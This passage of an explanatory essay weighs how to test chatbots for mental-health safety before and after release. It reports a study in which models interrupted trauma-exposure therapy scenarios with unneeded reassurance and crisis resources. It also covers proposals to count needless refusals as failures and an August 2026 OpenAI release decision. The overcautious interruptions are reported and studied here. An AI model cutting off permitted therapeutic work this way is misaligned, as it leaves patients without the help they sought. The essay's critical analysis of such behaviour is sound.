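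The Ash figure is weak evidence of a benefit because Reason gives no comparison with people who did not use the app. Short-term relief also does not rule out later harm, as *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* points out. Both are reasons for uncertainty, so a developer that cut people off would also risk harming them.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that caution can interfere with therapy. The researchers gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients with trauma deliberately revisit a frightening memory. The models often interrupted this work by calming the patient, offering false reassurance or inserting crisis resources. They scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22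 to 0.33 for whether the reply suited the therapy.

These results come from AI graders and written scenarios, so they do not show that any patient got worse. Most people who confide in ChatGPT are not doing a structured therapy exercise, and for some of them an interruption may be the right response. Still, the study shows that grading that rewards every mention of a crisis line could make models' responses worse.

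Suhas and colleagues respond by asking for more tests, including one for whether a model follows the therapy it claims to provide. A release test could also count needless refusals and abrupt endings as failures, much as developers already measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Developers would still have to decide how many needless interruptions are acceptable to catch one more real crisis, a value judgment that each now makes privately.

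### What each position would require on release day

| Position | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Outcomes cannot be tested in advance | Make no claim that the model is safe for prolonged use, and either begin a study of its users or delay the release until a trial is complete |
| Unacceptable behaviour can be tested | Show that the model meets pass marks set in advance, on both public and private cases, without abandoning users who need help |
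| Testing must continue after release | Meet the same pass marks, release the model to a random share of users first, open a channel for reports of harm, and publish the results that would lead to withdrawal |

Someone who believes that the harm cannot be tested in advance could conclude either that the developer should wait or that it may as well release the model and watch for harm. *Technological folie à deux* recommends that companies deploy systems sold as medical devices conservatively until they thoroughly understand the risks.

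OpenAI's August 2026 update shows how the positions differ in practice. OpenAI released the update despite a significant drop in its simulated self-harm score, after an online trial showed no increase in bad replies. Under a rule against significant declines, OpenAI would have had to fix the model first. Someone who cares only about outcomes for users would find neither result sufficient, since both measured the model's replies. Continuous assurance could have allowed a limited release, but OpenAI would have had to publish the size of its online trial and the failure rate at which it would withdraw the update.
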